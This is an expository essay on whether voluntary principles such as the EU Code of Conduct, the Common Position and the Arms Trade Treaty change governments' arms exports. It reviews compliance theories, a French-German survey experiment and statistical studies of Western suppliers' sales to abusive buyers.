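# Do Voluntary Principles Change What Organisations Ship? Evidence from Export Controls

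## What export controls and voluntary principles are

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. They cover weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut parts for cars or missiles. Governments and companies also publish principles about whom they will supply, many of which carry no penalty if broken. Western European governments agreed on principles of this kind for arms sales in the early 1990s, and AI developers now make similar promises about who may use their models. More than thirty years of arms exports give some evidence on whether such promises change what organisations ship.

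### From order to delivery

A manufacturer that receives an order for fifty armoured vehicles from a foreign interior ministry first checks its government's control list, the list of items that need an export licence. Armoured vehicles are on practically every such list, so the firm applies for a licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export. The application names the goods, their value, the end user (who finally receives them) and the end use (what the end user does with them). The buyer's government normally supplies an end-user certificate, a signed document naming both the end user and the end use. Licensing offices in the European Union need evidence of this sort because Article 5 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Common Position 2008/944/CFSP* (2008), the EU's common rules on arms exports, requires "reliable prior knowledge of end use" before they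 grant a licence.

The office then assesses the risk. Officials ask whether the ministry could use the vehicles against demonstrators, and whether a militia or a neighbouring state might obtain them. The second risk is called diversion, the movement of an item from its declared recipient to an undeclared one, and it is hard to judge from another country. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, holds that the duty to assess falls on the state as a whole, so a licensing officer must gather whatever any part of the government could reasonably find out, including the findings of UN investigators.

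Some governments require a firm to ask permission before it opens negotiations, and rejecting that request may count as a refusal under the EU rules. An approval may cover one shipment or many. Bauer and Bromley (2004), in *The European Union Code of Conduct on Arms Exports*, report that Britain issued 7,145 standard licences in 2003, each for specified items to a specified recipient. It also issued or amended 542 open licences, which allowed repeated shipments of specified goods to specified destinations. Nobody could collect a total value for the open licences. Sales under agreements between the British government and another government needed no licence.

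An export licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige anyone to complete it, so delivery may follow in months or years, or never. European Union members issued over 31,000 licences in 2024, with a combined value of nearly €316 billion, according to an EU statement on the *Arms Trade Treaty* (2026). The value of actual deliveries can be far smaller. Bauer and Bromley found that only five governments consistently gave figures for both licences and actual exports in three successive EU annual reports from the early 2000s.

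Few export control rules apply after delivery. Since April 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025) has allowed EU governments to require end users to accept specific checks on what happens to the goods, but it does not oblige them to.

### From company codes to penalties

Commitments about supply differ in who makes them and what happens when they are broken. The loosest is a company's own code, which sets out the customers it will refuse even when the law allows the sale. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, for example, recommend that companies investigate how their business affects human rights, and an arms manufacturer can write such a check into its sales procedures. Unless national law requires the check, nobody outside the firm can compel it to carry one out. In 2023 Austria, Ireland and Mexico proposed that governments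 draw up practical guidance on these checks for the arms trade. Maletta and Héau report in *The Arms Trade Treaty* that an international conference on arms exports left the proposal out of its final report because participating governments disagreed about industry's role.

A politically binding code is a public promise that governments make to each other with no legal duty to keep it. The EU Code of Conduct on Arms Exports of 1998 was one. A rule can also be legally binding but have no outside court or agency to enforce it, like the Common Position that replaced the Code in 2008.

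Licence requirements for companies are backed by penalties. In Britain it is a crime to export listed goods without a licence, and a firm can lose licensing privileges for lesser breaches. In its annual report on arms exports in 2008, the UK government described a new procedure for firms that use open general licences, which let a company ship certain goods without applying each time. If inspectors found the same fault on consecutive visits, the licensing office could suspend the firm's use of these licences. The government reported early signs that the procedure was working.

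These penalties fall on the exporter, though. If a ministry grants a licence against its own government's principles, the shipment is still lawful, and customs officers have no reason to stop it. Any force behind a government's promise about its own licensing must therefore come from something other than these penalties.

### The EU Code and the Common Position

Bauer and Bromley trace the Code to the end of the Cold War. Until then, Western European governments had largely decided whether to sell arms to a buyer by which bloc it sided with. Afterwards, arms markets shrank and competition grew, which raised the danger of undercutting, where one exporter supplies a buyer that another has refused. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 and the war that followed had also shown European governments that weapons they exported might be used against their own troops or their allies'. The twelve members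 of the European Community agreed on eight criteria for arms exports in 1991 and 1992. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, set them out in more detail and adopted the Code in June 1998.

A government that followed the Code tested each licence application against all eight.

| Criterion | What the licensing office asks | If the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would the export break an embargo (a ban on supplying named items to a named country or group), a treaty or another international commitment? | Refuse |
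| 2 | Is there a clear risk that the buyer will use the goods for repression at home? | Refuse |
| 3 | Would the goods provoke or prolong armed conflict in the buyer's country, or worsen existing tensions there? | Refuse |
| 4 | Is there a clear risk that the buyer will attack another country with them, or press a territorial claim by force? | Refuse |
| 5 | Could the goods endanger member states or their allies? | Take into account |
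| 6 | What is the buyer's record on terrorism, alliances and international law? | Take into account |
| 7 | Might somebody else obtain the goods, through diversion or re-export? | Take into account |
| 8 | Can the country afford the purchase without serious harm to its development? | Take into account |

The first criterion covered commitments under the informal regimes through which governments coordinate controls on dual-use items. Bauer and Bromley regard it as the only one of the four "refuse" criteria with a settled meaning, and say the other three left governments "substantial scope for interpretation". Two officials reading the same file can honestly disagree about whether a risk is clear. Governments could also consider their own commercial and industrial interests, but the Code barred them from letting those interests affect how they applied the criteria.

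The Code had a procedure against undercutting. A government that refused a licence sent the other members a notice with its reasons. For the next three years, any member that wanted to approve an essentially identical sale had to consult the refusing government first. It could still approve the sale, but it had to explain why. The members kept the notices and consultations confidential, so outsiders could not look up which government had refused a sale or which had then approved it.

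In December 2008 the Council replaced the Code with the Common Position, which kept the eight criteria but put them in firmer language. Under the first criterion, for instance, a licence that "should be refused" became one that "shall be denied". Ministers added serious violations of the laws of war to the grounds for refusal in the second criterion, and extended the rules to brokers, goods in transit, and software or technology that a firm sends electronically. Every member that exports military equipment now had to publish a national report. The Code had required only a confidential report, although from 1999 the members published a joint version under pressure from the European Parliament and campaign groups.

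Article 4 of the Common Position still leaves the decision on each sale to "the national discretion of each Member State", in almost the same words as the Code. Despite the change of legal status, the EU's Court of Justice has, with narrow exceptions, no jurisdiction over the Common Position, because it belongs to the EU's foreign and security policy. The European Commission cannot sue a member state for ignoring it. Enforcement falls to national parliaments, and to national courts where national law allows it. The April 2025 revision kept this arrangement, but added serious gender-based violence to the grounds for refusal and sanctions evasion to the risks officials must consider. Sales records are needed to determine whether governments sold less to dangerous buyers after 1998 or 2008.

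### The Arms Trade Treaty

The widest agreement on the subject is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 and which came into force in December 2014. It covers conventional weapons from warships to small arms. Under Article 6 of *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), a government must not authorise a transfer if it would breach a UN arms embargo or the government's other treaty obligations, or if the government knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians. If Article 6 does not rule the export out, the government moves on to Article 7 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2021). It assesses whether the arms could undermine peace, or could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. It considers measures that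 might reduce the danger, and must refuse if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", and governments interpret the risk threshold differently (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Fact Sheet*, 2025). Each state enforces the treaty through its own laws, and no international body can overrule a licence.

Each party must also send the treaty's secretariat a yearly report on its arms exports and imports, but may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The secretariat had received 61 per cent of the reports due for 2025 by late August 2026, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026).

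In August 2026 the treaty had 118 parties, and another 25 states had signed without ratifying, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). One of those signatories, the United States, told the UN in 2019 that it would not join. The ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status* page lists China, France, Germany and Britain as parties, Israel and Türkiye as signatories only, and Russia as a state that never signed. The United States (42 per cent), Russia (6.8), Israel (4.4) and Türkiye (1.8) together accounted for 55 per cent of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25, based on the market shares in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). Wilton Park's *Universalisation* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the top fifty exporters are parties or signatories, but that figure counts every country equally, whatever its export volume, and includes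 the United States as a signatory.

### The counterfactual problem

A promise matters only if it changes what an organisation ships. Researchers cannot observe what the organisation would have shipped without the promise, which they call the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

Under the EU rules, a refusal counts as one only "where a sale would otherwise have come about". An official can often judge that for a single application, but it is harder to know why the government refused, since the same ministry might have turned the buyer down under its older national rules. Some restraint goes unrecorded because a firm that expects a refusal may never apply. If the buyer gets equivalent vehicles from another country, the promise has changed what one exporter shipped but not what the buyer owns.

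Comparing governments that promised restraint with governments that did not is also difficult, because those that promised may be the ones that would have refrained anyway. The treaty has 118 parties, but George and colleagues could identify only 66 states that supplied any major arms in 2021–25. At least 52 parties therefore had no recorded exports of tanks, aircraft or warships in those years, and gave up little by promising to restrain such sales.

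Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Say that one group of governments signs a code and another does not. Before the code, the signers sell €20 million of arms a year to repressive governments and the others sell €100 million. Afterwards the figures are €15 million and €95 million. Anybody who looks only at the later years sees a gap of €80 million and may credit the code with all of it. A comparison of the signers with their own past credits it with €5 million. But the non-signers' sales fell by €5 million too, and the gap between the groups was €80 million before anybody signed, so the best estimate of the code's effect is zero. In general:

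observed gap = effect of the promise + gap that would have existed without it

Even the estimate of zero depends on the assumption that sales by the two groups would have moved in parallel without the code.

Arms exports rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to codes. Russia, which never signed the treaty, exported 64 per cent less in 2021–25 than in 2016–20, largely because it delivered less to Algeria, China and Egypt. Italy, bound by both the treaty and the Common Position, exported 157 per cent more, and over half of its exports went to the Middle East. It would be a mistake to attribute either change to the country's commitments or lack of them.

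Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Governments may sign up when a past customer has just embarrassed them, as Iraq embarrassed several European suppliers in 1990. Their sales to such customers would then be unusually high when they sign and would probably fall afterwards, even without a code.

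## Why a promise without a penalty might or might not bind

International relations scholars have proposed several ways a promise without a formal penalty might still restrain arms sales, and each would show up differently in the sales records.

### Identity, calculation and hypocrisy

Governments may keep promises because of how they see themselves. Officials who think of their country as a defender of human rights ask what such a country ought to do with an application from a repressive ministry, and they refuse it. The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen called this the logic of appropriateness, and contrasted it with a logic of consequences, in which decision-makers work out what they will gain or lose from each option. A promise can hold without any penalty under the logic of appropriateness, but under the logic of consequences it holds only if the government would lose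 something by breaking it.

Krasner (2001) argues in *Rethinking the sovereign state model* that consequences usually outweigh principles in international politics. He borrows the idea of organised hypocrisy from the organisation theorist Nils Brunsson and applies it to sovereignty. The term describes a lasting gap between what an organisation says and what it does, caused by conflicting pressures. Governments have long endorsed the rule that states should not interfere in each other's internal affairs, yet by Krasner's account every major peace treaty since 1648 has broken it or a related rule. Both the rules and the breaches have persisted. Rulers endorse contradictory principles, such as human rights and non-intervention, and answer to several constituencies, of which the domestic ones matter most.

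A promise can fail to bind even if nobody lied when making it. The diplomats who negotiate arms agreements mostly come from foreign ministries, which care about the country's standing, but other ministries with closer ties to industry or the armed forces have a say in individual licences.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, applied the idea to arms sales. Refusing a sale hurts the manufacturer, its workers and the politicians who represent them, and it may strain an alliance. The people it protects live abroad and cannot vote in the exporting country. Perkins and Neumayer therefore expected governments to meet the demand for ethics mainly with speeches and non-binding principles, and their study of four large Western exporters largely bore this out. They concede that the two logics overlap, since a minister who protects jobs at home may regard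 that as a moral duty. They also allow for exceptions, because refusing may serve a government's own interests too when abuses are bad enough to cause international outrage.

The exception for outrage makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can explain any sale as hypocrisy and any refusal as the result of enough outrage. To be useful, it needs a way to predict when outrage will matter.

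### Reputation abroad and at home

Jennifer Erickson, a political scientist at Boston College, separates the decision to sign an agreement from the decision to follow it, and explains each by the influence of a different audience. She defends this argument against three reviewers of her book *Dangerous Trade* in Wohlforth, Busby and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 14* (2017). The book uses statistics for 22 exporters and 67 interviews with officials, campaigners, arms companies and experts, most of them in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and the United States.

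She argues that governments signed to look good to other governments. Her interviewees expected no material gain from the new rules and doubted they would do much to curb conflict or abuse. But they wanted other countries to see theirs as responsible, and before 2009 they did not want to be grouped with the United States, then the most prominent opponent of an arms trade treaty. European officials told her that it was hard to oppose a policy that Britain and others had already endorsed.

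Governments follow the rules to protect their reputation at home. Most voters pay no attention to arms exports until journalists or campaigners expose a sale that plainly contradicts the government's stated values. Ministers fear such scandals even though voters rarely punish them at the polls. A scandal is likely when the government publishes enough about its exports for outsiders to find the sale and campaign groups are active enough to look. Where either condition is missing, Erickson expects little restraint.

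Belgium allows a comparison within one country. After a scandal over small arms sent to Nepal, the federal government handed licensing decisions to the regions, which come under the same EU criteria. Flanders has a strong tradition of campaign groups, which have kept public attention on its government's arms decisions. Wallonia has few such groups, and its government has put the economic benefits of exports ahead of the risk of scandal. The regions also differ in other ways, and the Walloon economy may depend more on the arms trade.

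In Britain, a scandal led to the promise itself. Revelations about British arms for Iraq became an issue in the 1997 election, which Labour won after promising to clean up arms exports. The new government then led the drafting of the EU Code. Erickson also traces the earlier shared European standards partly to disclosures that some governments had secretly armed Iraq during its war with Iran.

Joshua Busby, one of the reviewers in Wohlforth and colleagues, asked what counts as an active campaign community or a transparent government, and which standard Erickson used to judge compliance in years when the standards were still changing. He also suspected that this kind of reputation matters mainly to diplomats, and he pointed to an old worry among exporters that if they do not sell, the Chinese will.

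Even if Erickson's account is right, it predicts only a modest effect. She argues that governments adjust their behaviour "case-by-case at the margins", holding back the sales most likely to reach the newspapers. Such restraint could be real and still barely show up in a country's total exports.

*Punishing the violators?* (Erickson, 2019) examines how governments respond to severe human rights abuse, armed conflict, nuclear weapons programmes and support for terrorism. Governments impose economic sanctions and arms embargoes in only a small share of cases, yet violations remain rare. Erickson suggests that something besides material punishment encourages compliance. But violations may also be rare because most states never wanted to do what is forbidden.

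### Whether agreements only record what members already intended

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, generalised that explanation. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with their treaties although hardly anyone enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare these scholars to a school board member who has cut the budget for orchestra rehearsals. She finds about as many mistakes at concerts in her own district as in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only mean that the treaty required little.

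The board member failed to measure the difficulty of the music. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call the equivalent the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement as the agreed cuts get deeper, so the threat that deters cheating has to grow too. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods. Even if the threat is to end cooperation for good, the two countries cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Undercutting puts a similar strain on an arms code.

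*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) tested the argument thoroughly in an unrelated field, using yearly records for up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and services. The Fund does not directly reward countries for accepting it or punish them for declining. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. Signing probably does not explain all of this gap, because among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before signature. The Fund generally encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions.

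An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between countries and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. Von Stein also controlled for differences that can't be measured directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. Her comparable estimate was about 13 points, and she concluded that the promise itself had little effect.

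Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that an agreement can both select its members and bind them. A government that expects a breach to embarrass it will not sign until it thinks it can comply, so we would expect a promise with force to produce some selection. Some of the changes governments make before signing may also be effects of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also showed that most of von Stein's reduction in the estimated effect came from changes to the statistical model other than the correction for selection. For countries with restrictions in the previous year, removing only that correction raised her estimate from 9.8 to 13.7 points.

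They then paired new signatories with countries that had a near-identical record but did not sign. In the year after signature, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a margin of error running from about 4 to 43 points. Pairing cannot remove unmeasured differences between the countries. Intentions also change after signature. Warren and co-authors later found that a shift in the governing party's place on the political spectrum affected whether a country kept such commitments.

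The exchange suggests that signing has a real but uncertain effect, much smaller than the raw gap between signatories and non-signatories. It would be rash to assume that even this effect carries over to arms sales, because the Fund consults its members every year and banks and traders notice when a government blocks payments, whereas licensing files are mostly confidential.

Arms exports also fit the selection argument less neatly than currency rules. If governments had signed only what they already practised, their sales should have matched the criteria from the start. Erickson found that for the most part practice changed neither before governments signed nor afterwards. The loose wording of the criteria may explain why governments could still sign, since it leaves no agreed way to judge which sales break them.

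### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple inequality shows how these accounts fit together. Suppose an exporter makes a sale whenever

m > p·c + (1 − q)·v

Here m is the profit, p is the chance that a breach of the promise becomes known, and c is what the exporter would then lose. The chance that a rival supplies the buyer anyway is q, and v is the value the exporter places on the buyer going without. The term p·c represents reputation. The other term represents concern about what the buyer would do with the goods, and it shrinks as q rises because refusing achieves nothing if a rival delivers.

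The figures below are invented. Profit is 10 throughout, c is 20 and v is 8.

| Kind of promise | p | q | p·c | (1 − q)·v | Sum | Does the exporter sell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criterion, rivals ready to sell | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Breach easier to expose, rivals still ready to sell | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 | No |
| Breach hard to expose, rivals hold back | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 | Yes |
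| Named ban that rivals share | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.4 | No |

Raising p alone only just stops the sale, and with a profit of 11 the exporter would still sell. Lowering q alone does not stop it. Even if no rival would sell, the sum would be exactly 10 and the exporter would be indifferent between selling and refusing. Restraint by rivals still helps, because it reduces the publicity needed to stop the sale. With q at 0.9 the sale stops once p reaches 0.46, and with q at 0.2 it stops once p reaches 0.18. The EU's system of notifying other members of refusals mainly affects q.

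These results depend on the values chosen. If the exporter cared more about the buyer going without, with v at 20, it would also refuse in the third row. A contract worth 20 would go ahead even under the named ban.

The promise may account for only part of c. Suppose that c for the same sale would be only 5 if the exporter had never promised anything, because nobody could call it a hypocrite when the sale was exposed. In the last row, the sum would then be 8.9 and the sale would go ahead, so the promise prevents it. In the first row, the exporter sells with or without a promise.

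The inequality does not describe an exporter that refuses on principle, because neither secrecy nor a rival's readiness to sell would make the sale more acceptable to it. Including such an exporter would require adding a cost that does not vary with p or q. That cost would have to be at least 7.2 to stop the sale in the first row.

The inequality also assumes that c stays the same whatever rivals do. A minister caught approving a bad sale may hope to escape blame by saying that another country would have made it, but this works only if the public accepts the excuse.

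### What French and German voters hold against a sale

Between October 2020 and January 2021, political scientists ran an online survey experiment with 3,250 adults in Germany and 3,367 in France. Each respondent saw six pairs of invented arms deals, chose one deal from each pair and rated all twelve on a seven-point scale. Nine features described each deal, and the researchers set them at random:

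- the buyer's form of government, its human rights record and whether it was at war
- the value of the contract and the number of jobs involved
- whether the buyer was an important trade partner, and whether it was an important security partner
- the type of equipment, and which other countries were already supplying the buyer

The researchers never named the buyer. They varied the deals' features at random, so they could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a deal.

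The buyer's conduct mattered most. Respondents were 19 percentage points less likely to choose a deal if the buyer severely violated human rights than if it respected them, and 15 points less likely if the violations were milder. They were 16 points less likely to choose a deal if the buyer was fighting an aggressive war than if it was at peace, and 11 points less likely if it was an autocracy than if it was a democracy. The highest contract value made them only 7 points more likely to choose a deal than the lowest, and a security partnership made them 6 points more likely. Jobs, a common public argument for arms sales, added about 1.4 points.

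The excuse that someone else will sell had little appeal to respondents, who were 2 points less likely to choose a deal when a hostile country was already supplying the buyer than when they had no information about other suppliers. A hostile supplier did weaken their other objections. It reduced the loss of support over human rights violations by about 14 per cent and over war by about 22 per cent, but left the loss over autocracy much the same. The reduction on human rights is far smaller than in the inequality, where a rival that is almost certain to sell removes most of the exporter's concern about the buyer. By contrast, support rose by 8 points when NATO allies were already supplying the buyer.

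Some people objected to any sale. Respondents also read a short text about a single deal, which in one version was a lucrative sale to a democracy that respected human rights. About 15 per cent of those who read that version rejected it along with all twelve of the other deals. Three quarters of these objectors gave clear reasons of principle in their own words, so at least 11 per cent were principled opponents, with 16 per cent in Germany and 10 per cent in France. They also rated a party's position on arms exports as more important to their vote than other respondents did. German respondents overall were more hostile than French ones to deals with severe human rights abusers, which fits Erickson's finding that German governments are more sensitive to arms scandals.

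The experiment supports one premise of her account, that a sale to a repressive buyer will displease the public if the public hears of it. But the experiment showed respondents the facts of every deal, in effect setting p to 1, and few people see such facts outside a survey. It also did not measure whether ministers change their decisions in response to public anger. None of the nine features was a broken promise, so the results cannot separate anger at hypocrisy from anger at the sale itself. If voters object only to the sale, a government that never signed a code would face the same anger, and a code could add to the pressure only by making bad sales easier to find and criticise.

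## Arms sales by governments that had promised restraint

Researchers need sales records to tell whether governments held back, because surveys can show only which sales voters dislike. Since about 2000, political scientists have compared the main Western suppliers' arms exports with their customers' human rights records. Their results conflict, partly because most countries buy nothing from a given supplier in a given year, and partly because buyers differ in many ways besides how they treat their citizens.

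### Whether to sell, and how much

An exporter first decides whether to supply a buyer at all, which researchers call the gatekeeping stage, and then how much to supply. Most studies estimate the two decisions separately, using all possible buyers for the first and only the countries that received arms for the second. Those recipients may be unusual in ways that also affect how much they buy, so some researchers estimate both decisions jointly, with a model that the economist James Heckman published in 1979.

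A hypothetical example shows why it matters to separate whether a country receives arms from how much it receives. Suppose an exporter has 50 possible customers with good human rights records and 50 with bad ones. It sells €10 million of arms to each of 20 countries with good records and €25 million to each of 8 with bad records. Both groups receive €200 million, so a comparison of totals shows no restraint. Yet the exporter supplied 40 per cent of the countries with good records and only 16 per cent of those with bad ones.

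Even that gap might not be due to restraint. If 30 of the countries with bad records could not afford modern weapons, the exporter supplied 8 of the 20 that could, which is again 40 per cent. Researchers therefore try to control for other factors that affect demand or the supplier's interests, such as the buyer's wealth, the size of its armed forces and its alliances.

Arms sales can also affect the buyer's human rights record. Shannon Blanton, a political scientist, found that arms imports by developing countries between 1982 and 1992 were associated with poor human rights conditions, and concluded that weapons make violent repression more feasible. If she is right, a supplier's past deliveries may have worsened the human rights scores that researchers now use to judge its sales. Perkins and Neumayer compared each year's deliveries with the buyer's record two years earlier, mainly because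 deliveries lag behind licences. That comparison is less able to rule out an effect of arms sales on human rights when the same supplier has armed the same government for decades.

Long relationships between arms suppliers and buyers are common. *A Dynamic Separable Network Model with Actor Heterogeneity* (2018), a statistical analysis of the global arms trade, treats starting to supply a country and continuing to supply it as different processes. Alliances and similar political systems mattered a great deal for starting, while the buyer's economy, and especially its military spending, mattered more for continuing. A promise about human rights may therefore be most likely to affect sales to new customers, but most studies count new and old customers together.

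### American sales after the Cold War

The most encouraging result comes from *Foreign Policy in Transition?* (Blanton 2005), which applied Heckman's model to American arms agreements with developing countries from 1981 to 2002. It scored each buyer's human rights record by averaging ratings from US State Department and Amnesty International reports. During the Cold War, this record did not significantly affect whether a country could buy arms, although democracies were more likely to qualify. After the Cold War, both human rights and democracy affected eligibility. The human rights record had no effect on how much qualifying countries received.

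Jimmy Carter promised in 1977 to promote respect for human rights in the countries that the United States armed, and Thrall, Cohen and Dorminey (2020) note that every president since has issued a directive stressing care in arms sales. If Blanton is right, these promises had little effect until the United States stopped competing with the Soviet Union for allies. The end of that rivalry made it easier to refuse sales, but the rules also changed. The Clinton administration issued a directive in 1995 that promised unilateral restraint where sales raised human rights issues, and in 1997 Congress passed the first Leahy Law, which bars assistance to foreign military units credibly implicated in gross abuses. Comparing the two periods therefore cannot separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new circumstances.

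Few countries have failed to qualify for US arms. The United States has sold major weapons and related military support to 167 countries since 2002, according to the Cato Institute's *Risky Business*.

### Four exporters compared

Perkins and Neumayer used a similar two-step method for France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which together supplied about 60 per cent of the arms that went to developing countries between 1992 and 2004. Their data came from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which estimates deliveries of major weapons such as aircraft, ships, missiles and armoured vehicles. SIPRI values each weapon by what it typically costs to produce, so gifts and discounted sales count in full. Perkins and Neumayer scored human rights from 1, where political murder and torture are rare, to 5, where both are widespread.

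The table gives their gatekeeping results as odds, meaning the chance that a country received major weapons in a year divided by the chance that it did not. A minus sign means the exporter was less likely to supply a more abusive government. The margins of error are approximate and derived from the published coefficients.

| Exporter | Share of country-years with a delivery | Change in odds for each step towards worse abuse | 95 per cent margin of error |
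|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14% | +20% | −15% to +68% |
| Germany | 14% | +9% | −29% to +67% |
| Britain | 11% | −9% | −40% to +37% |
| United States | 25% | +25% | −11% to +75% |

None of the four estimates differs reliably from zero. But the margins are wide, and the British one includes a 40 per cent fall in the odds for each step, which would be strong restraint. The American margin includes a fall of at most 11 per cent. When Perkins and Neumayer compared the worst abusers with all other countries, they found that the United States was more likely to supply the abusers.

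More abusive governments received a larger share of American arms exports. The share rose by roughly 28 per cent with each step up the scale of abuse, though this result is only just significant at a loose threshold. France and Britain gave larger shares to autocracies. On the French estimate, a complete autocracy would receive 3.6 times the share of a complete democracy that was otherwise the same. Germany gave larger shares to democracies, but Perkins and Neumayer found no such preference when they tested only whether it avoided the most autocratic governments. Alliances mattered far more at the gatekeeping stage, where an ally of the United States had over three times the odds of being chosen as a recipient compared with a country without an alliance.

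Perkins and Neumayer suggest several reasons why Blanton found a stronger effect of human rights on arms sales. Her data include small arms, which Washington may control more strictly, and record agreements instead of deliveries. She also left out alliances, trade, distance and the buyer's military capacity. If countries with better human rights records are more often allies, she may have attributed sales to human rights that Washington made because of the alliance. But governments may choose allies partly for their human rights records, in which case controlling for alliances hides some of the effect. Nobody has settled which explanation accounts for the difference.

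### Weapons that suit repression

A government worried about repression might refuse to sell armoured vehicles but still sell fighter jets, which are of little use against demonstrators. Johnson and Willardson, in *Human Rights and Democratic Arms Transfers*, tested this idea on the same four exporters from 1976 to 2009. They ranked weapons by how well they suit abuse at home. Armoured vehicles ranked highest among land weapons, and combat and transport helicopters ranked highest among aircraft. Air defence systems and bombers ranked lowest.

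They found clear restraint only in American sales of land weapons, and only towards the worst abusers, those scoring at least seven on a scale from zero to eight. This restraint was about as strong for air defence systems as for armoured vehicles, which is odd if officials were considering how buyers would use the weapons. Abusive governments were more likely to receive American aircraft of the types suited to repression. Some British and French estimates pointed towards restraint, but the effect on the chance of a sale was too small to distinguish from zero.

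The American pattern also changed over time. Johnson and Willardson found some restraint on land weapons during the Cold War, a period in which Blanton had found no effect of human rights. They found no restraint in either category after the attacks of September 2001. They suspect that suppliers wanted to support friendly governments in the Middle East and North Africa, several of which could also pay well.

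An episode from the 1990s fits the idea better than the statistics do. The United States made attack helicopter sales to Turkey conditional on better treatment of the Kurds, and Turkey looked for other suppliers, including Russia, though it remained a large customer for Western fighter aircraft.

Studies of governments that made no comparable promise would help, but few exist. Indra de Soysa and Paul Midford compared Chinese and American arms deliveries from 1989 to 2006, and other scholars cite them as showing that China did better at avoiding abusive governments. But they treated arms as the cause and the buyer's human rights record as the outcome, as the political science blog Duck of Minerva pointed out. Johnson and Willardson add that de Soysa and Midford excluded countries that bought from neither supplier. Without those countries, the comparison cannot be used to study the gatekeeping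 stage, when a supplier decides whether to sell to a country at all.

### Germany's rules and German sales

German governments have long described their export policy as restrictive. Schulze, Pamp and Thurner (2017), in *Economic Incentives and the Effectiveness of Nonproliferation Norms*, tested this claim against deliveries of major weapons from 1953 to 2013, again using Heckman's model. Germany often broke its own standards by supplying countries that were at war, in civil war or severely violating human rights, but it fully complied with multilateral embargoes after 1990. Schulze and colleagues blame vague rules and secretive decisions. In the earlier inequality, vague rules lower the penalty for breaking a promise, because ministers can deny that they broke it, and secrecy lowers the chance of exposure.

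Platte-Burghardt and Leuffen (2016), in *German Arms Exports*, similarly found no sign that human rights played an important role in German decisions from 1992 to 2013. They used a two-stage model and a new dataset. According to Johnson and Willardson, the study even found that abusive governments were more likely to receive German weapons and received more of them.

IFAIR's *German Arms Transfer to North Africa and the Middle East* reports that between 1999 and 2013 Germany granted 4,351 licences for military equipment to 12 states in the region that had internal conflicts, and refused 171. The refusals made up under 4 per cent of the decisions and under 2 per cent of the value, at €76 million against €4.5 billion granted. These percentages leave out sales that firms never applied for, and they do not separate items that would worry a licensing officer from items that would not.

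The German government has had little means of checking the effect of its arms export policy. Fuhrhop (2025), in *Rüstungsexporte als Instrument deutscher Sicherheitspolitik*, urged it to set clearer aims and acquire tools for measuring whether it achieved them.

### Before and after the 1998 Code

The studies above mostly test whether exporters treated abusive buyers differently from other buyers. That is a fair way to judge whether a government kept its promises, but a poor way to judge whether the promises changed its behaviour.

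Bromley and Brzoska (2008) came closer to answering the second question by comparing EU members' exports of major weapons before and after they adopted the Code of Conduct in 1998. They looked at the types of destination that the criteria were meant to protect or exclude, and measured the changes against the worldwide trend. Bromley (2008) gives the main results in *The Impact on Domestic Policy of the EU Code of Conduct*. Sales to countries in conflict and to countries with human rights abuses fell by more than the global trend. Sales to the other types of destination, such as low-income countries, did not fall overall. The members' exports had hardly become more alike, although harmonisation was one of the Code's main aims.

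This comparison is the best statistical evidence that the Code had an effect, but it assumes that EU sales would otherwise have followed the global trend. The true effect may be larger than the comparison implies, because EU governments had already agreed the criteria in 1991 and 1992 and so had promised restraint before 1998. Thirteen other European countries, whose exports are part of the global trend, also signed up to the Code's principles soon after 1998. The effect may instead be smaller, because the scandals over Iraq had already made several governments more cautious, and that caution might have lasted without a code.

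Erickson (2013) examined EU exports from 1990 to 2004 and questioned whether members' sales matched the EU's stated values. Her work still supports a modest effect of the Code. Johnson and Willardson report that, in her analysis, European suppliers were more likely to arm states with poor records, but the Code reduced this tendency.

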